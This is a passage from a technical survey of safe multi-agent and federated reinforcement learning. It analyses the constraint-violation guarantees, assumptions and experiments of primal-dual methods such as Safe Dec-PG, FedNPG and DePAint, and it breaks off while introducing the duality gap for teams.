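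Agents can at least use consensus to measure the constraint violation. In the second version of the networked actor-critic, every agent's $\mu_i$ converges to the team's average reward when the policies are fixed. If the agents use costs instead of rewards, each one learns the team's average cost, which the multiplier update needs. Safe Dec-PG and other constrained methods build on this kind of averaging, and some also average the multipliers. But using the same averaging for costs does not by itself extend the reward guarantees to the cost limit.

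One reason is that errors in the reward and cost estimates have different consequences. If every agent overestimates the team's average reward by 0.5 in all situations, the policy gradient is unaffected, because it depends only on which actions are better than others. But if they all underestimate the team's cost by 0.5, the team settles at a true cost of 10.5 when the limit is 10, and the agents can't detect the error by comparing estimates because their estimates agree. The averaging weights that skewed the total on the line of three would produce this kind of error.

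Agents can also compute the average correctly and still miss a violation of an individual limit. Suppose the three agents with costs of 3, 5 and 6 each have a limit of 5. Their average cost is 4.67, so a team that checks only the average will not detect that the third agent is over its limit.

None of these guarantees covers every policy used during learning. The 2018 theorem applies only in the limit of infinitely many steps. Luo and Li's rates bound the squared gradient averaged over the whole run, and Chen and colleagues' rates apply to a policy drawn at random from the run. This is reasonable for reward, since later steps soon outweigh a poor start. But when cost must stay below a limit, a good average over the run can include a long early stretch of violations. A small gradient is not evidence of safety either, because the gradient of the reward can be zero at a policy whose cost is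 far above the limit.

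## Federated learning when each participant sees a different constraint

Averaging over a sparse network is slow, but a server can return the exact average in one round. Federated reinforcement learning uses such a server to average the models that participants train, each on its own copy of a task. Cheruiyot and colleagues note that all-to-all communication can replace the server.

Suppose three clinics each learn when to adjust the dose of a drug, and each can monitor only one side effect, which differs from clinic to clinic. They want a single dosing policy that keeps all three side effects within limits.

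### Separate copies and a shared environment

A dose given in one clinic does not affect patients in another, so each clinic can measure its own cost and attribute it to the policy it ran.

*Constraint-Aware Aggregation for Federated Reinforcement Learning in Microgrid Energy Coordination* (Haider and Mason, 2026) simulates five farms that charge batteries from one power line with a capacity of 12 units. When demand averages 1.5 units per farm, two farms can charge at the full rate of 2 units, which brings the total load to 11.5. A third would raise it to 13.5 and overload the line. Each farm observes only the price, its own battery and its own demand, so it can't tell whether charging is safe.

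The clinics' constraints interact only through the shared policy. Changing the policy to reduce one side effect may worsen another, but no clinic's actions affect the side effects at another clinic. A guarantee for the clinics therefore does not carry over to the farms.

### Splitting the Lagrangian

Jin, Zhang and Zhang (2024), in *Federated Reinforcement Learning with Constraint Heterogeneity*, give a primal-dual method for problems like that of the clinics. All $N$ participants have the same states, actions, transition probabilities and reward. Participant $i$ observes the reward and one cost $c_i$ with its limit $d_i$. A coordinator who saw everything would work with

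$$\mathcal L(\pi,\lambda)=J(\pi)+\sum_{i=1}^N\lambda_i\big(d_i-J_{c_i}(\pi)\big).$$

No participant can evaluate this sum, but it splits into $N$ local Lagrangians,

$$\mathcal L_i(\pi,\lambda_i)=\tfrac1N J(\pi)+\lambda_i\big(d_i-J_{c_i}(\pi)\big),\qquad \sum_i\mathcal L_i=\mathcal L,$$

and participant $i$ observes everything that $\mathcal L_i$ contains.

In the first section's example, the risky action has a reward of 3 and a cost of 4, and the safe action has a reward of 0.6 and no cost. Suppose there are three participants, each counting a third of the reward, and only the first observes the cost, with a multiplier of 0.7. The first participant values the risky action at $3/3-0.7\times4=-1.8$ and the safe one at 0.2. The other two value them at 1 and 0.2. Two of the three prefer the risky action, but the values add up to 0.2 for the risky action and 0.6 for the safe one, the same totals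 a coordinator would have calculated.

Training proceeds in rounds:

1. Every participant starts from the server's current policy and runs it in its own copy of the environment to estimate the return and its own cost.
2. It changes the policy to increase $\mathcal L_i$, then updates $\lambda_i$ from its own cost.
3. It repeats these local steps until it has taken $E$ of them.
4. The server averages the policies and sends back the result. The participants keep their own multipliers.

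(The general listing of the algorithm has the wrong sign in the multiplier update, which would lower the penalty on a violated constraint. The detailed versions and the proof have it right.)

If $E=1$, averaging the local steps gives a step along the coordinator's gradient, scaled by $1/N$. A larger $E$ reduces communication but lets each participant's policy drift towards the optimum of its own Lagrangian. In the example, if all three participants trained to convergence at fixed multipliers and the server then averaged their action probabilities, the resulting policy would take the risky action two times out of three, while the coordinator would never take it.

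Jin and colleagues bound the drift. The expected distance between a participant's policy parameters and the last policy from the server is at most

$$(E-1)\,\eta\,G\left(\frac{N}{(1-\gamma)\,\xi}+1\right),$$

where $\eta$ is the policy step size and $G$ bounds the size of the gradient estimates. The number $\xi$ is the slack: some policy must satisfy every limit with at least $\xi$ to spare. With four participants, $\gamma=0.99$ and a slack of 0.5, the last factor is 801. It is this large because multipliers can grow very high when slack is small, and a participant with a high multiplier takes large steps that the others don't share.

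### The convergence theorem

The theorem covers FedNPG, the version of the method that uses the natural gradient. After $T$ local steps, with a policy step size proportional to $1/(N\sqrt T)$ and a multiplier step size proportional to $1/\sqrt T$, the total constraint violation is at most of order

$$\frac{|\mathcal A|\,E\,N}{(1-\gamma)^3\sqrt T}+\frac{\sqrt{\varepsilon_{\text{bias}}+p/K}}{(1-\gamma)^{2.5}},$$

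ignoring logarithms. Here $|\mathcal A|$ is the number of actions, $p$ the number of policy parameters, $K$ the number of samples per step, and $\varepsilon_{\text{bias}}$ the error from approximating the natural gradient with the chosen kind of policy. The shortfall in return has the same bound, except that the exponent 2.5 becomes 3.5. Only the first term shrinks with longer training, and making it ten times smaller takes a hundred times as many steps.

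More participants make the bound worse here, although they tend to help in ordinary federated learning. *On Global Convergence Rates for Federated Softmax Policy Gradient under Heterogeneous Environments* (2025) reports a speed-up proportional to the number of agents when their environments are identical or differ slightly. When each participant sees a different constraint, however, each new participant also adds a constraint. Jin and colleagues point out that the bounds for a learner who sees all the costs also grow with the number of constraints.

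Two of the assumptions matter most for safety. First, the policy class must be able to approximate any policy, which rules out a duality gap. Jin and colleagues concede that this may seem stringent. Second, some policy must satisfy every constraint with slack $\xi$, and the proof caps the multipliers at $2/((1-\gamma)\xi)$. Setting that cap requires knowing how much slack all the constraints leave jointly, but no participant observes more than one of them. In their experiments, Jin and colleagues simply used caps of 1, 2 and 10. A cap that is too low can leave a constraint permanently violated.

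The theorem applies to the policy FedNPG returns, which is drawn at random from all those the server produced, and not to the last policy of the run. The bound compares the average of each cost over the run with its limit. If half the policies have a cost of 5 and the other half 15, the average is 10, so a limit of 10 is satisfied. A clinic that drew a new policy for every patient would meet the limit on average, but one that drew once and kept the result would have an even chance of a cost of 15. Half the policies used in training would also have been over the limit.

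The theorem also requires transition probabilities to be identical across participants. If the clinics' patients respond differently to the drug, a policy can keep a side effect within its limit at the clinic that monitors it but exceed the limit at the other two, which don't measure it. According to *FedGuide* (2026), an earlier analysis of federated learning in differing environments showed convergence only to a suboptimal solution that depends on how much the environments differ. With cost limits, such a solution might also violate the limits.

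### Experiments with up to four constraints

Jin and colleagues compared their methods with participants that trained alone on one constraint and with an "omniscient" learner that saw all of them. For larger problems they used FedPPO, which replaces the natural gradient with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common method that limits how far each update moves the policy. FedPPO participants also average the critics that estimate reward, but keep their cost critics private.

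In the CartPole task, a cart has to balance a pole. Two participants each observe a cost of 1 for every step the cart spends in a different set of narrow strips of the track, with a limit of 20 on each cost. At the centre of the track, the first cost applies just to the left and the second just to the right. A participant who knows only the first cost can avoid it by balancing slightly to the right, which incurs the second. Participants who trained alone satisfied their own constraint and violated the other. FedPPO satisfied both and reached the maximum reward, as did the omniscient learner. Results were similar on two other control tasks.

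The FedNPG experiments used smaller problems, including a 4-by-10 grid with three hazard zones and a wind that pushed the agent off course with probability 0.4. On this grid, FedNPG satisfied all three limits and earned about as much reward as the omniscient learner. A feasible policy can still enter each zone in about one run in seven, because each entry counts 10 toward a limit of 1.5, so Jin and colleagues are not quite right to say that the limits prohibit entering the zones.

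The experiments show that the method can work, but they give little evidence of how well it scales. None had more than four constraints, and the results are learning curves without a table of final costs. The experiments on small problems also averaged the participants' action probabilities, whereas the theorem averages their policy parameters. If one participant takes a risky action with probability 0.9 and another with probability 0.01, averaging the probabilities gives 0.455. Averaging the parameters of a softmax policy, which sets probabilities in proportion to the exponentials of its parameters, gives 0.23. The theorem's average may well be better for safety, because it gives more weight to a participant that almost never takes the risky action.

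### Replacing the server with a sparse graph

Jin and colleagues do not analyse the case without a server, but local steps have the same effect as the skipped rounds of averaging in the previous section. If the participants move apart by at most $B$ during each set of $E$ local steps and then average once with their neighbours, the remaining disagreement levels off at no more than $\sigma B/(1-\sigma)$. This bound is zero with a server, about $7B$ on the ring of 10 and about $760B$ on the ring of 100.

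Disagreement between participants' policies is a particular problem when only one participant can observe each cost. Suppose the owner of a constraint has a policy with a cost of exactly 10, the limit, while a participant at the far end of the network has a slightly different policy with a cost of 11. The owner sees no violation and leaves its multiplier unchanged, and the other participant cannot see the cost at all. In their proof, Jin and colleagues bound the difference in cost between two policies by $|\mathcal A|L/(1-\gamma)^2$ times the distance between their parameters, where $L$ limits how fast the log-probabilities change. With five actions and $\gamma=0.99$, that factor is $50{,}000L$. This is a worst case, but it means that a proof of safety needs very close agreement.

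*Federated Natural Policy Gradient and Actor Critic Methods for Multi-task Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Cen and colleagues, 2023) solves the serverless problem for reward alone. Participants share an environment but have private rewards. They average the logarithms of their policies with neighbours and use gradient tracking to estimate the team's value function. With exact values, the average shortfall in return falls as $T^{-2/3}$, compared with $T^{-1}$ when all participants are connected to each other. The paper also bounds the distance between each participant's policy and the average policy. But its bound on return applies to the average policy, which may not be any participant's own, and a limit on cost has to hold for the policies that participants actually run.

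Zeng, Doan and Romberg (2024), in *Natural Policy Gradient and Actor Critic Methods for Constrained Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning*, do bound violations for every participant's own policy. Each participant has its own task, with return $J_i$, and the common policy must keep $J_i$ between a lower limit $\ell_i$ and an upper limit $u_i$. Participant $i$ updates its policy parameters by

$$\theta_i\leftarrow\sum_j W_{ij}\theta_j+\alpha\left(\tfrac1N+\lambda_i-\nu_i\right)Q_i,$$

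where $Q_i$ is the value function for its own task, and $\lambda_i$ and $\nu_i$ are the multipliers for the lower and upper limits. Only the policy parameters travel over the network. If task $i$ falls below its lower limit, $\lambda_i$ rises, participant $i$ pushes harder for its own task, and the push reaches the others through averaging. Multipliers can therefore stay with their owners even without a server.

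With exact gradients, the average shortfall in return and the average total violation, measured on any participant's policy, are both at most of order

$$\frac{N^{5/4}}{\sqrt{1-\sigma}\;K^{1/2}}$$

after $K$ iterations. When participants learn from samples, $K^{1/2}$ becomes $K^{1/6}$, apart from a logarithm, so a bound ten times smaller takes a million times as many iterations. Going from a ring of 10 to a ring of 100 makes the bound about 175 times larger, a factor of 18 from the extra participants and 10 from the smaller spectral gap.

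As stated, this theorem adds up the violations from each iteration, so slack in one iteration cannot cancel an excess in another. This claim is stronger than the one Jin and colleagues make. It is also stronger than the single-agent theorem the analysis builds on (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2020), which averages over iterations before measuring the violation. Primal-dual methods tend to oscillate around the constraint limits, so it is safer to rely only on the weaker, averaged version.

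The other conditions are familiar: a fixed, connected graph with two-way links, a doubly stochastic mixing matrix, some slack in every constraint, and the same transition probabilities for everyone. The limits apply to the same returns the team maximises, so a common reward with separate costs does not fit directly. The theorem doesn't cover adding a second critic for the cost, although that looks like a modest change. Participants also take a random action a small fraction of the time while collecting samples, and the theorem covers only the violations of the policy without this exploration.

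Zeng and colleagues tested the version with exact gradients on three mazes, where reaching the goal earned rewards of 10, 100 and 1,000 respectively. Without constraints, the third maze dominated the average, and the participants learned a route that did badly in the other two. With minimum returns of 5, 50 and 500, all three participants converged to a route that was acceptable in every maze, and the violations went to zero. Participants can also share their multipliers. *Scalable Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via State Augmentation and Consensus* (2026) averages them between neighbours and bounds the violation for agents with separable dynamics.

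### Safe federated methods of 2026

Even with a server, keeping multipliers with their owners has a drawback, because a participant's multipliers go stale when it misses rounds. Luo, Upadhyay and colleagues (2026) call this problem "dual drift" in *First-Order Softmax Weighted Switching Gradient Method for Distributed Stochastic Minimax Optimization*, and their method uses no multipliers. In each round, the participants report how far they are from their limits, and the server combines the reports with weights that strongly favour the worst one. Everyone then works on the objective if the result is within a tolerance, and on reducing violations otherwise.

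Luo and colleagues prove a bound on constraint violation. When all participants take part, the method reaches an objective within $\varepsilon$ of the best and exceeds the constraint limits by at most $\varepsilon$, using on the order of $\varepsilon^{-4}$ gradient samples. The bound holds with high probability for even the worst-off participant, including when participants' data differ. But the proof requires every objective and constraint to be a convex function of the parameters. The expected cost of a policy generally isn't, so the theorem does not cover the safe reinforcement learning task on which they also tested the method.

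Switching depends on noisy cost estimates, and a wrong estimate makes every participant optimize the wrong objective. *Variance Reduction for Stochastic Switching in Functionally Constrained Federated Optimization* (2026) smooths the estimates over time. In a version of CartPole where each participant had its own cost limit, reward rose faster with smoothed estimates than with only the latest one.

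The farms of Haider and Mason are a harder case because each farm's cost depends on what the others do. After each run, a coordinator calculates the overload from all the farms' actions and divides it among them in proportion to the power they drew. The server then gives more weight to the models of farms with high rewards and small shares of the overload. This division is crude. If three farms charge and two do not, the overload is 1.5 units, and the coordinator assigns 22% of it to the two that are not charging.

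The results depend heavily on how much weight the server puts on violations. With one of the rules, raising the weight from 0.5 to 1.5 reduced the mean violation per farm over a 40-step episode from 10.19 to 0.90. The 0.90 is the best result from 11 settings, and its standard deviation across five training runs was 1.74, so it is probably too optimistic. Haider and Mason prefer a simpler rule that subtracts a farm's share of the overload from its average reward, and they report fewer violations and higher rewards than with plain averaging. The subtraction is very unlikely to be the reason. In the example above, it changes the difference between a charging farm and an idle one by about 0.2, while their electricity bills differ by 20, so the rule mostly favours farms that buy little power.

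Haider and Mason support their method with experiments, not with a bound on violations. The method keeps raw trajectories only partly private, since the coordinator needs everyone's actions to calculate the overload. More has been proved about reward. Liang, Zhang and Xue (2026), in *Provably Efficient Federated Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, prove that federated learners can match the best known bound on lost reward for multi-agent learning with linear function approximation, with communication that grows only logarithmically with the number of episodes. Their bound covers only reward, so a team can satisfy it and still overload the line.

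## Adding safety constraints on a fixed network

Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2021) introduced Safe Dec-PG (safe decentralised policy gradient) in *Decentralized Policy Gradient Descent Ascent for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. It is for agents that share an environment and are connected by a fixed network, with no coordinator. Haider and Mason's farms also affect one another's safety, but they need a coordinator to divide up the overload. Zeng and colleagues don't use a coordinator, but each of their participants learns in a separate copy of the environment. In Safe Dec-PG, every agent observes the global state and all actions, but only its own reward and safety cost. That cost can depend on the joint action, so the constraints are coupled.

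### A copy of the whole team's policy

Suppose a robot has a limit on how often others bump into it. Only this robot observes the cost, but its teammates have to change their behavior. In the networked actor-critic, agents pass on such information through their critics. In Safe Dec-PG, which has no shared critic, agent $i$ keeps a copy $x_i$ of the whole team's policy parameters and works out how each teammate's parameters affect its own reward and cost. The agents then average their copies, which passes agent $i$'s corrections to its teammates.

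Let $J_i(x)$ be the expected return from agent $i$'s reward when the team uses parameters $x$, and let $g_i(x)=J_{c_i}(x)-d_i$ be the amount by which its cost exceeds its limit. The team maximises the average of the $J_i$ subject to $g_i(x)\le 0$ for every agent. (Lu and colleagues write each constraint as a safety score that must stay above a threshold, which only changes the signs.) The agents run the current policies $K$ times for $T$ steps, and agent $i$ estimates the gradient of its own Lagrangian, $f_i=J_i-\lambda_i g_i$, by

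$$h_i=\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^t\big(r_i^{k,t}-\lambda_i c_i^{k,t}\big)\sum_{u=0}^{t}\nabla\log\pi_{x_i}(\mathbf a^{k,u}\mid s^{k,u}).$$

The inner sum credits each reward or cost to all the actions up to that moment. The joint policy is a product with one factor per agent, so this gradient depends on every teammate's action, and agent $i$ must observe them all.

Each iteration has three steps:

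1. Agent $i$ averages its copy with its neighbours' copies and moves along its estimate of the team's gradient: $x_i\leftarrow\sum_j W_{ij}x_j+\alpha y_i$.
2. It computes a new $h_i$ and updates that estimate by gradient tracking: $y_i\leftarrow\sum_j W_{ij}y_j+h_i^{\text{new}}-h_i^{\text{old}}$.
3. It measures its own cost and updates its own multiplier, keeping it between 0 and a cap $\Lambda$: $\lambda_i\leftarrow\big[(1-\rho\tau)\lambda_i+\rho\,g_i(x_i)\big]_0^{\Lambda}$.

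(The published tracking formula evaluates the old and new gradients at the same multiplier and starts the $y_i$ at zero without ever adding the first gradient. Taken literally, with exact gradients and a common starting policy, the $y_i$ would stay at zero and no policy would ever change. The version above is the standard one, with $h_i^{\text{old}}=0$ at the start.)

Agents don't share their multipliers, but the messages they do send are large. In the test by Lu and colleagues, each agent's policy network has about 1,000 parameters. With five agents, each one therefore sends about 10,000 numbers to every neighbour per iteration, half of them for $x_i$ and half for $y_i$. With 100 agents and networks of the same size, each would send about 200,000.

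The factor $1-\rho\tau$ in the third step damps the multiplier by pulling it towards zero. In the first section's example, where the plain update raises the multiplier from 0.5 to 0.7, damping with $\tau=0.2$ gives 0.695. This matters to the proof because, without damping, the multiplier that penalises a violation most jumps from zero to the cap as soon as the cost crosses the limit, however small the violation. With damping, that multiplier is $g_i/\tau$ up to the cap, so it changes gradually.

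But damping introduces a bias. The multiplier settles where $g_i=\tau\lambda_i$, so with a multiplier of 0.7 and $\tau=0.2$, the cost stays 0.14 above its limit. Lu and colleagues make $\tau$ inversely proportional to the square root of the iteration number, so training a hundred times as long cuts this excess to a tenth.

### The convergence theorem

At an exact stationary point, the team's gradient is zero, every multiplier is at rest and all the copies agree. Lu and colleagues measure how far the team is from meeting these three conditions by

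$$G=\Big\|\frac1n\sum_i\nabla_x f_i(x_i,\lambda_i)\Big\|+\frac1n\sum_i\Big|\lambda_i-\big[\lambda_i+g_i(x_i)\big]_0^{\Lambda}\Big|+\frac1n\sum_i\|x_i-\bar x\|,$$

where $n$ is the number of agents and $\bar x$ the average copy. After $N$ iterations, the expected value of $G^2$ at a randomly chosen iteration is at most of order

$$\frac{\log N}{\sqrt N}+\sigma_g^2,$$

where $\sigma_g^2$ is the variance of the cost estimates. Ignoring logarithms, the first term means that the team needs about $\varepsilon^{-4}$ iterations to bring $G$ down to $\varepsilon$. The second term does not shrink with longer training. To remove it, the agents have to collect about $\sqrt N$ trajectories per iteration, which makes $\varepsilon^{-6}$ trajectories in all. A value of $G$ ten times smaller therefore takes ten thousand times as many iterations and a million times as many trajectories.

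The reward-only algorithm of Chen and colleagues needs about $\varepsilon^{-4}$ samples and $\varepsilon^{-2}$ communication rounds to reach a gradient of length $\varepsilon$. By these bounds, adding the constraints multiplies both requirements by $\varepsilon^{-2}$, a factor of 100 for $\varepsilon=0.1$. Lu and colleagues compare their $\varepsilon^{-4}$ with rates of $\varepsilon^{-6}$ and $\varepsilon^{-8}$ for two earlier centralised algorithms, but Safe Dec-PG also needs $\varepsilon^{-6}$ when counted in trajectories.

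The theorem requires a fixed, connected network with doubly stochastic weights. Rewards, costs and the gradients of the log-policies must be bounded, and the costs and Lagrangian gradients must change smoothly with the parameters. Some policy must satisfy every constraint with slack, and the multipliers must stay below the cap.

On a sparse network, a larger team can learn more slowly, because the rate also depends on the spectral gap, which the order notation omits. Lu and colleagues conclude otherwise because the number of agents does not appear in the rate.

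### When a small residual means a small violation

Only the middle term of $G$ compares costs directly with their limits. Agent $i$'s part of this term is its residual, $e_i=|\lambda_i-[\lambda_i+g_i]_0^{\Lambda}|$. If the cost is over its limit and adding the excess to the multiplier does not push it past its cap, the residual equals the excess. If the cost is under its limit, the residual is the smaller of the multiplier and the slack. So if the residual is at most $\varepsilon$ and the multiplier is more than $\varepsilon$ below its cap, the cost exceeds its limit by at most $\varepsilon$.

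The bound is weaker for a whole team because $G$ averages the residuals. With five agents and $G$ at 0.1, one agent can exceed its limit by 0.5 if the other four have residuals of zero.

When the multiplier is at its cap, the residual does not measure the violation. In the first section's example, the risky action, which has a cost of 4, is the better choice whenever the multiplier is below 0.6. If the limit is 2 and the cap is 0.5, the agent learns to take the risky action every time, and its multiplier stays at the cap. All three terms of $G$ then approach zero, even though the cost is twice the limit.

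A higher cap solves that problem, but not others. Suppose two robots carry a crate, and each can steer left or right. The cost is 4 if both steer left, 0 if both steer right, and 5 if they steer in different directions. The cost limit is 2, and the reward is always the same. The slack condition holds because the cost is 0 when both steer right. But if each robot starts out steering right less than one time in six, steering right more often would raise its expected cost, because its partner is probably steering left. Both robots learn to steer left every time, the cost settles at 4, and the multiplier climbs to its cap, however high that is. A larger multiplier only pushes them harder toward steering left. This failure comes from following local gradients and is separate from the duality gap.

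Each agent can check whether its own multiplier has reached the cap. If it has, a small $G$ is no evidence that the agent's constraint holds.

The residual in the theorem uses the true cost, but the agents have only noisy estimates of it. If an agent's cost varies from run to run with a standard deviation of 5, the average of 10 runs is typically off by 1.6. Reducing this error to 0.1 takes 2,500 runs per iteration. Short runs also distort the estimate. With $\gamma=0.99$, the first 20 steps carry less than a fifth of the total discounted weight, so an agent with a steady cost of 50 would measure less than 10 and appear to meet a limit of 10. Capturing 99% of the weight takes about 460 steps.

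Even with exact estimates, the theorem evaluates each constraint at the agent's own copy of the parameters, and no copy exactly matches the policy the team runs. For example, two vehicles may approach each other on a narrow road. In the first vehicle's copy, the first keeps left and the second keeps right, as seen from above. In the second vehicle's copy, the sides are swapped. Both copies are safe, but each vehicle takes its action from its own copy, so both end up on the left and collide. Each agent could test its full copy in a simulator before anyone acts on it and would find nothing wrong.

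The last term of $G$ guards against this, because it is large when the copies disagree. How much disagreement is safe depends on $L'$, the most that a cost can change per unit of distance between parameter vectors. If $G\le\varepsilon$, the parameters the team actually uses are within $2n\varepsilon$ of every agent's copy. So if every multiplier is also more than $n\varepsilon$ below its cap, each cost exceeds its limit by at most

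$$n\varepsilon\,(1+2L').$$

With five agents and $L'=100$, keeping the excess below 0.1 requires $\varepsilon$ to be about 0.0001. Since the number of iterations scales as $\varepsilon^{-4}$, this means roughly $10^{16}$ iterations. Safe Dec-PG may do far better in practice, but a designer cannot use the theorem to decide when to stop training.

### Five agents looking for landmarks

In the 2021 test, five agents each had to reach their own landmark without colliding. An agent's reward rose as it got closer to its landmark and fell by 1 at a collision. The constraint required a safety score, which rose with the distance between agents, to reach 0.8. Lu and colleagues compared Safe Dec-PG with a decentralised method that optimised only the reward. Safe Dec-PG achieved much higher safety scores and a similar reward.

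The result shows little more than that the constraint changes behaviour. The comparison included no other constrained method and no version of the baseline with a larger collision penalty, which might have done as well. The experiment also used 10 runs of 20 steps per iteration with a discount factor of 0.99, which is far from what the theorem requires. If the safety scores are never negative, the short runs err on the safe side, because they underestimate a score that the constraint requires to be high.

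### When agents should average their multipliers

In Safe Dec-PG, each multiplier belongs to a different constraint, so the agents have no reason to agree on one value. *DePAint* (Hassan, Wadith and colleagues, 2023) extends the method with momentum, which smooths the gradient estimates over iterations, and with constraints on single steps. It also has neighbours average their multipliers, so the team enforces only a limit on the average cost. If three agents with costs of 3, 5 and 6 each have a limit of 5, the common multiplier falls to zero because the average cost is below 5, while the third agent remains over its limit.

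Hassan and colleagues state that $n$ agents need on the order of $\varepsilon^{-3}/n$ samples, which would be much better than Safe Dec-PG. They take this rate from an analysis of policy gradients without constraints, which has no multipliers to adjust, so it does not carry over to the constrained problem. They also infer that the shape of the network does not affect convergence, because the mixing matrix does not appear in the rate. Their tests on rings, fully connected networks and bipartite networks gave similar curves, but with only three to five agents. A ring of three is fully connected, and on a ring of five with equal weights, one round of averaging removes almost half of the disagreement. The safety score, which had to stay at or above 10, declined during training, and Hassan and colleagues do not compare the curves with that limit.

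Averaging is right when the agents share a constraint, like the limit on the team's total cost in the first section. Kahe and Kebriaei (2024), in *A Distributed Primal-Dual Method for Constrained Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning with General Parameterization*, consider a limit $b$ on the team's average cost per step. Their method extends the networked actor-critic. Agent $i$ subtracts the penalty $\lambda_i(c_i-b)$ from its immediate reward and otherwise learns as before. Its multiplier follows

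$$\lambda_i\leftarrow\Big[\sum_j W_{ij}\lambda_j+\eta\,(\hat c_i-b)\Big]_0^{\Lambda},$$

where $\eta$ is a step size and $\hat c_i$ a running average of the agent's own cost. The agents exchange only critic parameters and multipliers, far less than copies of everybody's policies. But they still have to observe the global state and the joint action.

Kahe and Kebriaei prove that the multipliers reach consensus with probability 1. The links may vary at random, provided that the weights are doubly stochastic at every step and that a round of averaging reduces the expected disagreement. They also prove that the constraints hold if the final multiplier lies strictly between zero and the cap. The guarantee for Safe Dec-PG has the same condition on the cap, but here no violation remains in the limit of infinite training. They do not prove a convergence rate.

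The published proof has a gap. It treats each multiplier as if it eventually depended only on its own agent's cost. The multipliers could then settle below the cap only if every agent's own cost equalled $b$, which is impossible in Kahe and Kebriaei's test, where one agent's cost is always zero and $b$ is 0.75. The fix is probably simple. With doubly stochastic weights, the exchanges between neighbours cancel out in the team's average, so the common multiplier follows the average cost and settles where that cost equals the limit. The result then holds for the team's average, as intended, but not for each agent.

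The method is also slow by design, because the critics must learn much faster than the policies, and the policies much faster than the multipliers. In the test, the multiplier's step size at step $t$ was $t^{-0.9}$, so a constant excess of 0.1 would raise the multiplier by about 3 in the first million steps and by only 1 more in the next nine million.

Kahe and Kebriaei ran this test on a market with five firms that maximise their joint profit. The firms can gain by producing less to drive up the price, and the constraint in effect caps the average price at 3.75. With 10 market states and 10 production levels per firm, there were a million combinations of state and joint action, but each critic had only 20 parameters. The multipliers converged to the same value, and the violation stayed close to zero. They did not compare the method with any other.

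They also bound how far the result can be from the optimum, but the bound is at least as large as the cap on the multipliers, and the cap they derive is at least 1. Costs in their theory lie between 0 and 1, so when the limit holds with equality, any policy's cost is already within 1 of the optimum and the bound gives no information.

### Sending a message only when something has changed

All these methods send messages at every iteration, even when the parameters have hardly moved. Otani, Hayashi and Inuiguchi (2026), in *Multiagent Safe Reinforcement Learning by Decentralized Event-Triggered Min-Max Optimization*, let an agent stay silent until its parameters or multipliers have moved by more than a threshold since its last message. In the meantime, its neighbours use the last values they received. If $\hat x_i$ is what agent $i$ last sent, the averaging step becomes

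$$x_i\leftarrow x_i+\sum_j p_{ij}\,(\hat x_j-\hat x_i),$$

where the $p_{ij}$ are the averaging weights. The agent then takes a gradient step. It uses its own last message in the difference, and not its current value. With symmetric weights, whatever one agent gains in an exchange its neighbour loses, so silence does not distort the team's average.

The method is less decentralised than it appears, because each agent's Lagrangian contains the whole team's costs and multipliers. It therefore needs information that agents in Safe Dec-PG keep private. This looks avoidable, since the local Lagrangians would still add up to the same total if each agent included only its own cost, suitably scaled, as in the method of Jin and colleagues. The published Lagrangian also leaves out the cost limits, so unless the limits are already subtracted from the costs, the multiplier on any positive cost can only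 rise.

Otani and colleagues bound a measure of stationarity averaged over the run, but they omit the proofs for lack of space. Several terms of the bound do not shrink with more iterations. One is inversely proportional to the multiplier's step size, so it has a factor of 16,000 at the step size of 0.001 used in the test. The theorem therefore does not show that the agents get arbitrarily close to a stationary point, and it does not separately bound constraint violations.

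In the test, three agents crossed a 4-by-4 grid with a cliff along one edge, and the event trigger cut the number of messages by more than 60%. The saving is real for this small problem, but the theorem doesn't cover it, because the thresholds shrank as $50/\sqrt t$, too slowly for their sum to be finite. The evidence for safety is weaker. With a limit of 6 on the total cost, the first agent learned a detour that cost exactly 6, whereas without the limit it took a shorter route past slippery cells. Otani and colleagues give the shorter route's cost as 4. The 10% risk of falling at each of the two slippery cells raises the average to about 5.75, which is still within the limit, so the constraint cannot explain the detour on the costs they describe.

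| Method | Limits apply to | Each agent must observe | Network | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Dec-PG, Lu and colleagues | Each agent's cost | State, all actions | Fixed, connected, doubly stochastic | $G\le\varepsilon$ in about $\varepsilon^{-4}$ iterations; small violations if multipliers stay clear of the cap |
| DePAint, Hassan and colleagues | Each agent's cost, but averaging enforces only the mean | State, all actions | Fixed, connected, doubly stochastic | None for the constrained problem |
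| Distributed primal-dual, Kahe and Kebriaei | Team-average cost | State, all actions | Random links, doubly stochastic at every step | Convergence without a rate; limit holds if the final multiplier is below the cap |
| Event-triggered, Otani and colleagues | Each agent's cost | All agents' costs | Fixed, connected, two-way | Stationarity up to an error that does not vanish |

### Successors of 2025 and 2026

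Dai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Distributed Primal-Dual Algorithm for Constrained Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning under Coupled Policies*, present DSPD, a method that needs neither a global state nor a fixed network. As with $G$, a violated constraint adds nothing to their measure of stationarity once the multiplier is at its cap. They describe capped multipliers as standard practice, so methods outside the table probably have the same problem.

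*Scalable Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via State Augmentation and Consensus* instead bounds the constraint violation itself, for agents that share a limit but do not affect each other's states. The violation vanishes with more rounds of averaging, smaller multiplier steps or a better-connected network, provided the average multiplier converges to the right value. Shrinking step sizes ensure this in theory. The experiments used a fixed step size, which left a bounded error in the multiplier, but the multiplier still ended up close to the value a central learner would find.

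## Why Lagrange multipliers can fail for teams that act independently

A Lagrange multiplier can have exactly the right value and still not lead a team to a policy that satisfies its limits. The cause is the duality gap. At any price, a feasible policy scores at least its own return in the Lagrangian, because unused slack adds to the score. The highest Lagrangian score at any price is therefore at least the best feasible return. A multiplier method looks for the price at which this highest score is lowest, which is the dual value, and the duality gap is the difference

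$$\Delta=\min_{\lambda\ge0}\max_\pi \mathcal L(\pi,\lambda)-\max_{\pi\ \text{feasible}}J(\pi).$$

The duality gap $\Delta$ is zero for a single agent in a finite CMDP. *On the Duality Gap of Constrained Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Huang and Zhou, 2024) proves that it can be positive for teams that use product policies.

### Why one agent has no gap

An agent's return is a complicated function of its action probabilities, because a change in one state alters how often the agent visits the others. It is much simpler as a function of visit frequencies. Let $\nu(s,a)$ be the share of discounted time that the agent spends in state $s$ taking action $a$. Then

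$$J=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_{s,a}r(s,a)\,\nu(s,a),\qquad J_c=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_{s,a}c(s,a)\,\nu(s,a).$$

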